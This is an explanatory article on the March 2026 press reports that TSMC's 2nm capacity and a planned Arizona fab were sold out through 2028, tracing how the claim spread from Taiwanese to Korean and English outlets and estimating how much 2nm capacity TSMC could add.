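# The March 2026 report that TSMC's 2nm capacity and a planned Arizona fab were sold out

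## What was reported, and the terms needed to read it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is by far the largest maker of computer chips designed by other companies. Its customers include Nvidia, whose processors do much of the world's AI computing, as well as Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. On 30 March 2026 the Korea Herald, an English-language daily in Seoul, reported that customers had effectively booked all of TSMC's capacity for its newest generation of chips, called 2-nanometre (2nm), through 2028. It also reported that a planned Arizona factory, due to start production around 2030, was nearly fully booked, although construction had not begun.

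The financial news site Benzinga gave a full retelling in *TSMC's Supply Squeeze Through 2028 Could Be This Chipmaker's Big Break*. In that account the Korea Herald relied on "industry reports" and named no one at TSMC or its customers. Neither TSMC nor Samsung immediately answered Benzinga's request for comment. The story contains four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

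1. Customers have booked TSMC's 2nm capacity through 2028.
2. The main holders of that capacity are Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Apple.
3. TSMC has already promised nearly all the output of a planned Arizona fab (a fab is a chip factory).
4. Samsung is the only other company that can make 2nm chips.

Outlets worded the claim differently, and some of the differences matter. The South Korean daily Chosun Ilbo had reported earlier, in *Samsung secures Tesla, NVIDIA orders as TSMC faces AI-driven demand surge*, that the process was full "until 2028" and that customers had reserved the whole Arizona plant. Benzinga described the plant only as "nearing full allocation". Farooqui (2026), writing for the Samsung news site SamMobile on the day of the Korea Herald's report, used both "until 2028" and "through 2028" in the same short piece. The two phrases can differ by the whole of 2028's production,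 which would probably be the largest of the years in question because output of a new process grows over time.

### Designers and foundries

Until the late 1980s, a company that wanted to sell chips generally needed a factory, or fab, to make them. TSMC, founded in 1987, offered to do only the manufacturing. Such a company is called a foundry. TSMC sells no chips under its own name, and presents this as a promise never to compete with its customers. Companies that design chips but own no fab are called "fabless", and PhoneArena lists all four customers in the Korea Herald's story as fabless. These four are a small share of TSMC's customers by number, since it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025.

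A fabless company starts from the foundry's design rules, which specify what shapes a manufacturing process can print and how close together they can be. Its engineers draw the chip to those rules, usually try parts of it on test chips, and then hand the finished design over for manufacture, a step called tape-out. The foundry turns the design into masks, the stencils through which light prints the pattern on silicon layer by layer. The customer then buys the finished silicon. According to *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, in the technology newsletter Culpium, TSMC typically asks its clients how much they will need each quarter, plans its capacity, tells them what they will get and then asks them to pay for it.

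A tape-out is therefore good evidence that a customer means to use a process, but it gives little indication of how much the customer will buy. It also ties the design to one supplier. Samsung's design rules differ from TSMC's, so a company that can't get what it wants from TSMC cannot send the same files to Samsung.

Almost every version of the story mentions TSMC's size. ANI's *AI Boom Strains TSMC, Opens Door for Samsung in Chip Race* (2026) gives it "roughly 70 per cent" of the foundry market, while Chosun Ilbo gives it 72% and Samsung 7%. Both numbers for TSMC are sound, and they probably come from different counts. For the last quarter of 2025, the market research firm Counterpoint Research put TSMC at 72% and Samsung at 7%, while a rival firm, TrendForce, reported 70.4% and 7.1% in *AI Demand Drives 4Q25 Global Top 10 Foundries Revenue Up 2.6% QoQ* (2026). Counterpoint's share for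 Samsung includes chips that the foundry makes for Samsung's own products, so the share bought by outside customers was smaller.

These are shares of revenue from every generation of chip, so they do not measure any company's share of 2nm. They also depend on how the market is defined. TSMC prefers a wider definition that includes packaging, testing, mask-making and companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips, and on that basis it put its 2025 share at 40%. Counterpoint's estimate on a similar basis was 38%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global semiconductor foundry market hit a record $320 billion in 2025*.

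In March the Korean press presented TSMC's full order book as Samsung's opportunity. So far, however, TSMC's share of the foundry market has risen and Samsung's has fallen. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives TrendForce's figures for the second quarter of 2026 as 72.5% for TSMC and 5.9% for Samsung. Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter are 75% and 6.4%. Samsung's foundry revenue rose in both quarters, but more slowly than the market.

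### Wafers and yield

Foundries measure capacity in wafers. A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across for any modern advanced chip, on which a fab makes many chips that are later cut apart. A fab's capacity is usually given in wafers per month. In 2025, TSMC's capacity across all its processes was more than 17 million wafers, or about 1.4 million a month, with smaller wafers converted to their 300 mm equivalent.

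How many chips a wafer holds depends on their size. For a wafer of diameter d and a chip of area S, a common approximation is

N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the chip, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. A wafer holds about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor. It holds about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size AI companies use. A booking of a thousand wafers could therefore mean about 640,000 phone chips or 65,000 AI chips, before any losses.

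Specks of dust and small printing errors always ruin some chips, and the share that works is called the yield. Larger chips tend to have lower yields because each needs a larger area free of faults. If faults fell purely at random, a process on which 90% of 100 mm² chips worked would yield only 0.9⁸, or 43%, for chips eight times as large. If 60% of the smaller chips worked, the yield for the larger ones would be less than 2%. Actual yields for large chips are better than this because faults tend to cluster and designers can often switch off a damaged part of a big chip and sell the rest. Still, a yield figure is hard to interpret without the chip size. Benzinga relayed a yield of "around 60%" for Samsung's 2nm process from the Korea Herald's story, but did not say which chip it referred to.

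### What "2nm" refers to

Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node and has a name that looks like a length, such as 2nm. These names once corresponded to a dimension on the chip, but they no longer do. Moon (2026) rightly calls them "labels for successive generations of chipmaking technology" in *Why TSMC's capacity crunch opens the door for Samsung's foundry*, a later Korea Herald explainer.

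Every manufacturer chooses its own labels, so Samsung's 2nm process and TSMC's are different processes with similar names. Whether Samsung is the only other 2nm maker therefore depends partly on which processes are called 2nm. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) also counts Intel. According to the report, Intel's Panther Lake and Samsung's Exynos 2600 both reached the market as 2nm devices in the first quarter of 2026, while the first device with a TSMC 2nm chip was not due until the third. However, Panther Lake is Intel's own processor, so its release does not show whether Intel is ready to make 2nm chips for Nvidia.

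TSMC's first 2nm process is called N2. It follows the 3nm generation, N3, and TSMC usually compares it with N3E, an improved version of N3. The main physical change is in the transistor, a tiny switch. A large chip has tens of billions of them. In each transistor, current runs through a strip of silicon called the channel, and a voltage on an electrode beside it, called the gate, turns the current on or off. As channels shrink, the gate controls the current less effectively, and some leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off.

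In N3, the channel is an upright fin. The gate covers its top and both sides, but the bottom remains joined to the silicon underneath. According to TechSpot, N2 replaces the fin with a stack of horizontal nanosheets, and the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. The gate can then shut off the current more completely, and the chip can do the same work with less power.

The table below gives TSMC's figures for the gains. The N2 figures are as reported by Tom's Hardware, and the figures for the other two are from TSMC's technology page. N2P is a refined version of N2 with the same design rules, and TSMC thinks it could make up most N2 use.

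| Process | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 15% higher |
| N2P | N3E | 18% higher | 36% lower | 15% higher |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | up to 10% higher |

Density here means transistors per unit of area on a hypothetical mixed chip, which SemiWiki breaks down as 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analogue circuits. A chip of pure logic gains up to 20%. Neither figure is large by historical standards. TSMC says its 7nm process has three times the logic density of its 16nm process. Moving an unchanged design from N3E to N2 gives perhaps 15% more chips per wafer, if the yield is as good. The power saving is more substantial, and it is valuable both in phones and in data centres that cannot get more electricity.

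A16 is the follow-on to N2. Its name stands for 16 ångströms, or 1.6 nanometres, but is a label like the others. Its transistors are similar to N2's, according to a TSMC director quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update*, but its wiring is different. On an ordinary chip, power and signal wires share the limited space in the layers above the transistors. A16 moves the power wires to the back of the wafer and connects them to each transistor from below. This leaves the front free for signal wires and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. TSMC aims A16 at large processors that have dense wiring and use a lot of power, as AI chips do, and has said it should be ready for production in 2026.

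TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes A16 as built on the 2nm process and its design rules, and the company counts N2, N2P, A16 and their derivatives as its "2nm family". The press does not always specify whether "2nm" means N2 or the whole family. The distinction makes little difference for 2026, because A16 is only just arriving. It could matter a good deal for a claim that runs to 2028, because a customer who has reserved A16 wafers for that year is a 2nm customer only if the term covers the whole family.

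### Where N2 stood in March 2026

The ramp is the period in which output from a new process rises to the planned level. During the ramp, a foundry bears the cost of new equipment while it produces few wafers and yields are still improving. TSMC began volume production of N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025. When the Korea Herald's story appeared, N2 had been in volume production for between three and six months and had not yet contributed to the company's sales. TrendForce recorded N2's first revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

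On TSMC's July results call, the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said 2nm still accounted for only 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter, compared with 30% for 3nm and 33% for 5nm (LSEG, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He attributed a seven-day rise in inventory, to 87 days, mainly to the 2nm ramp, as TSMC was making wafers it had not yet sold. He expected 2nm production to increase steeply in the second half of the year, reducing gross margin by three to four percentage points.

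Almost all the wafers in the March story had therefore not yet been made. The customers who had "booked" them had a claim on TSMC's planned output. A foundry can raise its planned output when demand is strong, but the time needed to add capacity limits how much this helps. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts on the same call that developing a leading-edge technology and product, preparing the capacity and ramping it up to high volume takes more than five years.

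## How the story reached the Korea Herald

The Korea Herald's claims about TSMC came from Taiwan, where the Economic Daily News, one of the two main financial newspapers, had published them a week earlier. South Korean papers then reported them because of what they might mean for Samsung.

### From Taipei to Seoul

On Monday 23 March 2026 the Economic Daily News reported that TSMC could not meet the demand for 2nm wafers. The newspaper publishes in Chinese, so every English version is a translation or a summary. Those versions focus mainly on Nvidia. TradingPedia (2026), carrying a story from Investing.com, reported that Nvidia might have to redesign Feynman, an AI processor planned for 2028, because it could not get enough 2nm capacity. Meta was competing for the same wafers, and TSMC was likely to raise its prices. GMT8 Press' *TSMC's 2-nanometer process capacity is in serious shortage*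 (2026), a news flash from the same day, added that the shortage included A16 and that prices would rise for four years. It also mistakenly attributed the redesign of Feynman to TSMC instead of Nvidia.

The Arizona claim also came from the Economic Daily News, apparently in a separate article. TSMC calls its Phoenix site Fab 21 and is building it in phases, numbered P1, P2 and so on. The press usually counts each phase as a fab, so the "fourth fab" is P4. On 24 March, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) combined the booking story with one from the Commercial Times, the other big financial daily. The Commercial Times's supply-chain sources expected P2 to begin making 3nm chips as early as the second half of 2027, with work on P3 and P4 also ahead of plan. The Economic Daily News reported that customers had gradually reserved the next three fabs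 and were now reserving "angstrom-class" processes, meaning A16 and its successors.

In TrendForce's summary, the claim that the fourth fab (P4) was filling up is an inference from this last point, since customers were reserving the kind of process TSMC intended to run there. Zuhair's *TSMC's Arizona Fabs Are So Overbooked That Customers Are Already Reserving Capacity*, which seems to be based on the same Taiwanese article, goes further and describes the fab as "entirely booked". The difference matters because TSMC can also make A16 wafers in Taiwan, so a customer who reserves A16 has not necessarily reserved capacity in Arizona.

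Asia Business Daily's *Even Nvidia Can't Secure Supply*, published in Seoul on 28 March, combined the two stories and presented both the 2nm shortage and the Arizona fab as an opening for Samsung. It cited "industry sources" and Taiwanese media, and its two quotes from the Economic Daily News closely match the flash of 23 March. Chosun Ilbo ran a very similar article.

Chosun Ilbo attributed its information to the Economic Daily News and other sources "on the 20th", but the 2nm report appeared on the 23rd. Korean newspapers often date their sources this way, and the date can be misleading. Asia Business Daily, for example, dated its Taiwanese sources to 28 March, the day of its own article and five days after the report it was quoting. The Chosun Ilbo article does not show why the dates differ. The newspaper may have used an earlier Taiwanese article, or "20th" may be a slip for "29th", which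 would place its story just before the Korea Herald's.

The Korea Herald's story followed on 30 March. Judging by the outlets that relayed it, the story was mainly about Samsung and took TSMC's full order book as its premise. OnMSFT repeated quotations from two unnamed industry officials, one describing Samsung's efforts to run its factories more flexibly and the other wondering whether Samsung could turn the shortage into lasting growth. Officials who knew Samsung's plans may not have known what TSMC had sold. Sohail's *TSMC Can’t Keep Up With AI Demand* credited the newspaper with details of a Samsung plant that can switch between processors and memory. The Indian news agency ANI also based *AI Boom Strains TSMC, Opens Door for Samsung in Chip Race* on the Korea Herald, but its article mentions neither 2028 nor Arizona and predicts that shortages will last "through 2026", so ANI may have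 used a different article from the same newspaper.

Most English-speaking readers first saw the story on 31 March. Benzinga, whose article Webull also carried, relied on the Korea Herald and disclosed that it had used AI tools to produce part of the text. PC Gamer's *TSMC is reportedly sold out until 2028* relied on Chosun Ilbo instead and credited the newspaper with "multiple sources", though it had named only one, the Economic Daily News. Çıtak (2026), in *TSMC’s advanced chip capacity is booked out through 2028*, stated the bookings as fact and ended with the same anonymous quotation about Samsung that Chosun Ilbo had used. *TSMC’s 2nm Lines Are Booked Into 2028*, from the news-summary app Particle, credited "industry reports".

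### How the wording changed

The table lists the claims in the order they probably appeared. A dash means the outlet did not make the claim.

| Date (2026) | Outlet | Source it gave | TSMC's capacity | Fourth Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | GMT8 Press | None | 2nm queue runs to "after 2028" | – |
| 24 March | TradingPedia | Economic Daily News | 2nm full "until 2028 and potentially beyond" | – |
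| 24 March | TrendForce | Economic Daily News | – | Reservations "suggesting" that it is booked |
| 28 March | Asia Business Daily | Industry sources, Taiwanese media | TSMC full "until 2028" | "Fully booked" |
| Late March | Chosun Ilbo | Economic Daily News and others | 2nm full "until 2028" | "Fully reserved" |
| 30 March | Korea Herald, as relayed by Benzinga | "Industry reports" | 2nm "effectively booked out" through 2028 | "Nearing full allocation" |
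| 30 March | Farooqui | None | 2nm order book "filled through 2028" | – |
| About 30 March | Particle | "Industry reports" | 2nm and 3nm "effectively sold out through 2028" | "Largely preallocated" |
| 31 March | PC Gamer | Chosun Ilbo | TSMC "sold out until 2028" | "Fully booked" |
| 31 March | Çıtak | None | Advanced capacity "fully booked through 2028" | – |

The most important change was that a queue for capacity came to be reported as a sale. A queue that runs past 2028 means that customers have asked for more wafers than TSMC expects to make by then. They may have asked for more than they need, and TSMC may not have agreed to supply it. "Sold out" implies that TSMC has accepted the orders. The reports of 23 and 24 March already mixed the two ideas, but their main example was Nvidia, which could not get enough. A week later, Nvidia headed the list of companies that had secured the capacity.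 Both can be true, since a company can hold a large share of the wafers and still want more.

The other names on the list changed as well. The 23 and 24 March accounts of the 2nm report name only Nvidia and Meta. TrendForce's summary lists Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm as American companies that favor production outside Taiwan because of the political risk there. Chosun Ilbo said demand from the same four companies had filled the 2nm process, and it left out Meta. Chosun Ilbo or one of its sources probably merged the two Taiwanese stories. This chain of reports is poor evidence that the four are large 2nm customers, though they may well be.

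The difference between "until" and "through" may have come from translation, since Korean normally uses one particle, *kkaji*, for both and a translator has to choose. Chosun Ilbo's opening sentence describes capacity "for 2028" as effectively sold out, and Investing.com's account includes the phrase "and potentially beyond." Both suggest that the period includes 2028, so the Korea Herald's "through 2028" is probably more faithful to the Taiwanese report than "until 2028."

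The shortage reported on 23 March concerned 2nm and A16, but Asia Business Daily and PC Gamer described all of TSMC as booked or sold out. That is a much larger claim, since most of TSMC's sales come from older processes.

The Korea Herald published at about the same time as Chosun Ilbo or slightly later, but made a weaker claim about the Arizona fab, so the wording on that point did not get steadily stronger over time. Its reporter may have had better information or just been more careful.

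### Earlier reports that TSMC was sold out

Similar stories had circulated for at least a year, and one had a named source, TSMC's chief executive and chairman, C.C. Wei. On 6 March 2025, at a press conference with Taiwan's president to explain a new $100 billion investment in the United States, Wei told reporters that TSMC's American production lines were full. Accounts differ on how long they would stay full. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Chairman C.C. Wei* (2025), customers had booked 2025 and 2026, and demand continued into 2027. TVBS News' *C.C. Wei* (2025) reported that the 2027 lines were "already booked". A news report quoted on SemiWiki gave the period as "this year and the next two years", and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Arizona chip fab production is sold out through late 2027* restated this as late 2027.

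Tom's Hardware drew on Reuters, and the report on SemiWiki probably did too, so there are perhaps three separate accounts of the remark, two of which include 2027. Wei probably said that customers had booked 2027. Still, the reports differed by as much as a year, even though they covered a public statement by a named speaker. The March 2026 claim came from an unnamed source and was relayed more times, in three languages.

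Wei's remark also covered much less than the later stories did. The only Arizona fab then running made 4nm chips, as TrendForce later noted, so he was not describing 2nm capacity. TVBS News reported that he wanted to show that TSMC was expanding in America because customers wanted it to, not to secure subsidies. According to TrendForce, he argued that TSMC always builds production lines in response to customer demand. If so, a planned fab would normally have customers before it was built, and early reservations in Arizona would be less surprising than the headlines implied.

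The claim about the fourth Arizona fab was ten months old by March 2026. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's New U.S. Plants Already Fully Booked* carried the Economic Daily News version of 19 May 2025, which said big customers had secured output from the third plant and the three planned after it, which would include the fourth. The article named Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, and attributed their interest to political risk. It also forecast that about 20% of TSMC's capacity would be overseas by 2028, and that Taiwan and the United States would split production of the most advanced chips 70 to 30 by 2030.

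TrendForce's March 2026 summary of the Economic Daily News contains the same explanation and the same two forecasts. The newspaper seems to have reused its old material, adding that reservations now extended to the angstrom-class processes. Either the May 2025 report that customers had booked the fourth fab was premature, or the March 2026 report that it was full repeated old information.

The May 2025 article is also carelessly reported in places. It calls Mark Liu TSMC's chairman, although Wei held the post by then. It credits the 70-to-30 forecast to someone in Taiwan's securities industry, but then quotes the chairman as saying that Arizona would handle about 30% of this production, so the forecast was probably TSMC's own number.

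By early 2026, the "fully booked" reports had come to cover whole generations of chips. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) described 3nm capacity as full "through 2026–2027", with customers considering Samsung and Intel as a result. A few days later, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Tight Amid Mobile, HPC Demand* relayed a report from the Economic Daily News that orders from "global tech giants" had filled 2nm as well. That report was prompted by a dinner in Taipei on 31 January, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said TSMC would have to work at full stretch that year. His remark supports the claim of a general shortage, but the 2nm claim came from unnamed sources and gave no end date. The March reports added the end date of 2028.

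### How much the reports prove

The March articles are so closely related that having several of them adds almost no evidence. Every article that gives a traceable source for the 2nm bookings leads back to the Economic Daily News. None names a person at TSMC, a customer or a supplier who had seen the bookings. Supply-chain sources like those of the Commercial Times can know a lot about construction, because their companies install the equipment, but they have less reason to know which customers have reserved the wafers. Çıtak did cite one named person, Natarajan Ramachandran, a director at the chip company Broadcom, who had said TSMC was nearing its production limits. But he was talking about TSMC's output in general, and in Çıtak's account he gave no date.

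The press in both countries also had a reason to like the story. In Seoul, it offered hope for Samsung's foundry business, which had lost money for years. According to TrendForce, the Korean outlet ebn had reported before March that Samsung stood to gain from a gap in TSMC's 2nm supply. In June, Song (2026) drew the same conclusion in the Korean financial daily Edaily from reports that TSMC would raise its prices. In Taiwan, a shortage reflected well on the country's most valuable company as it prepared to charge more. None of this makes the claim false, but it helps explain why so many outlets repeated it without asking who had counted the bookings.

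In September the Korean daily Munhwa Ilbo published almost the same story about Samsung. Citing industry sources, it reported that Samsung's first fab in Taylor, Texas, was fully booked for 2nm production before it had opened (relayed in TrendForce's *Samsung Taylor Fab Reportedly Fully Booked for 2nm by Tesla, Broadcom, Arm*, 2026). Unlike the Arizona report, it linked the orders to particular chips, including Tesla's AI5 and AI6, which makes it easier to check.

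The shortage itself is better supported. In June, Central News Agency's *TSMC's Advanced Chip Capacity Tightens, Samsung Foundry Sees Surge in Inquiries* (2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that BYD, Google, AMD and Tesla were increasingly turning to Samsung because TSMC was so short of advanced capacity. Companies do not lightly consider moving a chip to another foundry, so their interest suggests that the shortage was serious, though it does not show how many years of wafers TSMC had promised.

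The most useful evidence on that point comes from late February, when Culpium, citing its own unnamed sources, reported that large blocks of N2 capacity were "close to sold out" for the next two years. It said bigger customers were booking two to three years ahead and TSMC was asking clients to apply for wafers as far out as the second quarter of 2027, but bookings were still available. Those two years end in early 2028, about ten months before the end of the period in the Korea Herald's story. TSMC could have filled the remaining capacity in the four weeks between the two reports, but the later report more likely described the same tight market in stronger terms.

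## How much 2nm capacity there is and how fast it can grow

TSMC does not publish its 2nm capacity in wafers. It has disclosed growth rates, the number of fab phases it is ramping and the share of its revenue that comes from N2, and journalists and analysts have estimated the rest. These disclosures and estimates are enough to show that most of the capacity in the Korea Herald's story did not exist in March 2026.

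### What counts as capacity

Installed capacity is the number of wafers a fab's equipment can process each month. Wafers started are those that enter the production line, which can be fewer if machines are down or orders are short. Chips come out months later because an advanced wafer goes through a very long series of steps, and some of the chips are faulty and can't be used.

Suppose a fab has room for 100,000 wafers a month and starts 95,000. If each wafer holds 65 large AI chips and 60% of them work, those wafers produce about 3.7 million good chips. Raising the yield to 80% would increase that to 4.9 million, the same gain as starting a third more wafers. In its results calls, TSMC has described N2's yield only as "good", so nobody outside the company and its customers can do this calculation with real numbers.

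The press usually quotes the monthly rate a fab should reach by the end of the year. While production is ramping up, that rate is much higher than the year's average. If capacity rises steadily from 30,000 wafers a month at the start of a year to 100,000 at the end, the average is 65,000 a month and the total for the year is 780,000 wafers. Multiplying the year-end rate by twelve would give 1.2 million, over 50% too high.

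### TSMC's statements and the press estimates

At its 2026 technology symposium, TSMC said it planned to ramp N2 in five fab phases during its first year, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post about the event, called this effectively unprecedented for a foundry. TSMC was aiming for first-year output about 45% above that of N3, which began its ramp in 2023. It expected combined N2 and A16 capacity to grow by 70% a year through 2028. At the October results call, Wei said the N2 family's annual capacity would more than double in 2027.

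None of these statements includes a number of wafers. The comparison with N3 doesn't provide one either, because TSMC hasn't published N3's first-year output and reports capacity only for all its processes combined.

Borecraft estimated N2 capacity at around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but noted that estimates ran as high as 140,000 and cautioned that the exact figure was uncertain. In August, TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) reported that capacity would reach nearly 100,000 by the end of the year. TechNode took this figure from a Chinese trade site, but the rest of the item relied on the Economic Daily News, the source of the booking story, so it may not be an independent check.

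The estimates range from 90,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. That gap of 50,000 is larger than the maximum output of Intel's main fab for its rival process, which is believed to be 40,000 wafers a month, according to Borecraft. A reasonable working figure is 100,000 because two of the three estimates are close to it, but it could easily be wrong by a fifth.

### What N2's sales indicate

TSMC's revenue figures are firmer than the capacity estimates, although they lag production. N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call. N3 accounted for 33%.

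Total revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter and $46.7 billion in the third. Applying the percentages to those totals gives N2 sales of about $1.2 billion and $3.7 billion, so sales roughly tripled in three months. Both amounts are slightly too high because total revenue also includes packaging and other services.

Converting revenue into wafers requires a price, which TSMC does not publish. The trade press has often put it at around $30,000 for an N2 wafer. At that price, TSMC sold at most about 13,000 N2 wafers a month in the second quarter and 42,000 a month in the third. The third-quarter figure is less than half the capacity estimated for the end of the year, but the two are compatible because most of the wafers sold that quarter had entered the fabs months earlier, when fewer machines were running.

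Other figures from the October call point to a fast ramp. TSMC's inventory, which had grown in the second quarter because of unfinished N2 wafers, fell from 87 days to 82. The company said it had shipped more wafers, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report with a long transcript of the call. Huang expected the steep ramp to continue to weigh on profit margins in the fourth quarter.

### How much of the 2028 capacity is new

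Growth of 70% a year means multiplying by 1.7 each year. From 2026 to 2028 that gives

1.7 × 1.7 = 2.89

Under TSMC's plan, there would be 289 wafers of 2nm capacity in 2028 for every 100 in 2026. About 65% of the capacity reported as sold out for 2028 would therefore be added after 2026. An even larger share was not yet running in March 2026, because most of that year's ramp was still to come.

The 70% rate and Wei's statement that annual capacity would more than double in 2027 can both be true if the 70% describes growth in monthly capacity from one year-end to the next and Wei was describing total capacity over the year. The table is based on the working figure of 100,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 and on the assumption that capacity began that year at 30,000 and rises steadily within each year.

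| Year | Year-end rate (wafers a month) | Average rate | Total for the year | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 | 65,000 | 780,000 | – |
| 2027 | 170,000 | 135,000 | 1,620,000 | 2.1 times |
| 2028 | 289,000 | 229,500 | 2,754,000 | 1.7 times |

The year-end rate grows by 70% each time, but total output more than doubles in 2027 because output was so low at the start of 2026. This is true if the rate at the start of 2026 was anywhere below 35,000 wafers a month. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast, and depend on a press estimate.

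TSMC may also have enlarged its plan. On the July call, an analyst asked whether the 70% rate from the symposium still held. Wei replied, "Okay, now is bigger," and gave no new number, according to LSEG's transcript. If annual capacity doubled in both 2027 and 2028, it would be four times the 2026 level by 2028, with 75% of it added after 2026.

The difference between "until 2028" and "through 2028" is large because, in the table, TSMC makes 53% of the three years' 2nm wafers in 2028, out of a total of about 5.2 million. If the bookings stopped at the start of that year, they would cover less than half of the wafers implied by the Korea Herald's wording.

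Wei's answer in July is another problem for the March claim. If TSMC raised its plan for 2028 after the story appeared, the extra wafers were not part of the capacity reported as "sold out" in March, although customers may have reserved them since.

### Why a new fab takes years

A foundry adds wafer capacity in five steps, which partly overlap. TSMC announces dates for whole fabs but no standard time for each step, so the times below are rough industry norms.

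| Step | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Builders lay foundations, put up the shell and connect power and water | One to two years in Taiwan, often longer in the United States |
| Cleanroom | Contractors install air filters and the pipes for gases and chemicals | About six months |
| Tools | Suppliers deliver the machines, often ordered a year or more ahead, and engineers install them | Six to twelve months |
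| Qualification | Engineers run test wafers until the results match those of an existing fab, and customers approve the chips | Three to six months |
| Ramp | The fab adds tools and raises wafer starts to the planned level | A year or more |

Two recent projects can be used to check these times. One is TSMC's second Arizona fab. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the building was complete in January 2026 and tools were due to be installed that year. By October, TSMC expected volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. On that schedule, going from a finished building to volume production will take at least 18 months, even though TSMC had brought the date forward.

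The other example is in Tainan, Taiwan. In October 2026, Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC would build another 3nm fab there and start production in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months from the announcement, including construction. It is probably close to the fastest TSMC can go, because it has made 3nm chips in Tainan for years and may have prepared the site before the announcement. Even at that pace, a fab approved the month after the Korea Herald's story would have started production in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and would still have been increasing production in 2028.

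In July, Wei quoted a lead time of more than five years, or five to seven for A14, the generation after N2. That also includes the time to invent the process and design the first products for it, so it does not apply to another N2 fab, which would use a process already in production. The lead time explains why TSMC could not have responded to the AI boom with an entirely new process.

### How many fabs TSMC is building

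Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, told an industry forum in Taiwan in September 2026 that the company used to build four or five fabs at a time and now had nearly 20 in progress. *台积电历史性扩张* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, says he also told the forum that TSMC's July forecast of its quarterly equipment purchases was about 1.9 times its December forecast, an increase he had not seen in 30 years.

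Reports of the October results call differ on the number of projects. 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026) gave nearly 20 fabs, while 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) gave nearly 25. In 张's article, the reporter's summary refers to nearly 25 projects, but in the transcript below it, Wei counts nearly 20 factories. AlphaSense's English summary also has "near 20".

The lower figure is more likely to be right. Wei broke it down into 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, which makes 18 or 19, and Hou had given the same breakdown six weeks earlier. The higher figure may include other projects or be a mistake.

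Both numbers include plants that aren't 2nm fabs. Some of the 13 Taiwanese plants are for advanced packaging, and TSMC plans to build the 13 "over the next several years", so some may be at an early stage. Several of the others are for 3nm. The total is good evidence of how stretched TSMC's builders and suppliers are, but it can't be converted into a number of 2nm wafers.

TSMC's executives have given different accounts of what could slow its expansion. In July, Huang told investors that the company did not foresee any bottlenecks because it worked with tool suppliers well in advance. In September, Hou told an industry audience that the biggest constraint was a shortage of construction workers and that equipment makers were also struggling to deliver on time. By October, Huang also acknowledged that tools were in tight supply. Hou had some reason to stress the difficulties, because he wanted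 suppliers to move faster. But his account is more specific, and Huang's October remarks partly support it, which suggests that TSMC could miss the growth rates it has published.

### What the money buys, and when

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it set a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year. In April it said it expected to spend near the top of that range. It raised the range to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July and kept it there in October. The July increase surprised investors, as analysts had expected about $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). S&P Global linked the new budget to faster investment in 2nm and advanced packaging.

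The middle of the new spending range is about 50% above what TSMC spent in 2025, but capacity will grow by a smaller percentage for three reasons. First, Huang told analysts in January that each thousand wafers a month of N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3. Second, tool prices are rising, which Wei named as the second reason for the July increase, after higher demand. Third, the 70% to 80% of the budget that TSMC allots to advanced processes, or roughly $42 billion to $51 billion, has to cover new 3nm fabs and early work on A14 as well as 2nm.

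Very little of the 2026 budget could produce extra wafers in 2026. A building started in the middle of the year would, by the norms above, produce its first wafers in 2028 and reach full output in 2029. Tools installed in a finished building in late 2026 can be making chips during 2027, and some of the expected doubling of N2 capacity that year must come from such purchases. But TSMC paid for those buildings from its budgets for 2025 and earlier, when it was spending much less. The number of finished cleanrooms therefore limits how much the larger budget can add before 2028.

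The AI companies in the March report had raised their demand faster than TSMC had raised its spending. TSMC had planned the fabs available in 2026 and 2027 two or three years earlier, based on the demand it expected then.

TSMC's caution contributed to the shortage. Fabs are expensive to run half-empty because the equipment costs the same however many wafers it processes. In January, Wei told analysts he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and had spent months questioning his customers, and their customers, about it. He added that a careless investment of this size would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. A foundry with that view will build less than its customers ask for, so some shortage is likely even when construction goes to plan.

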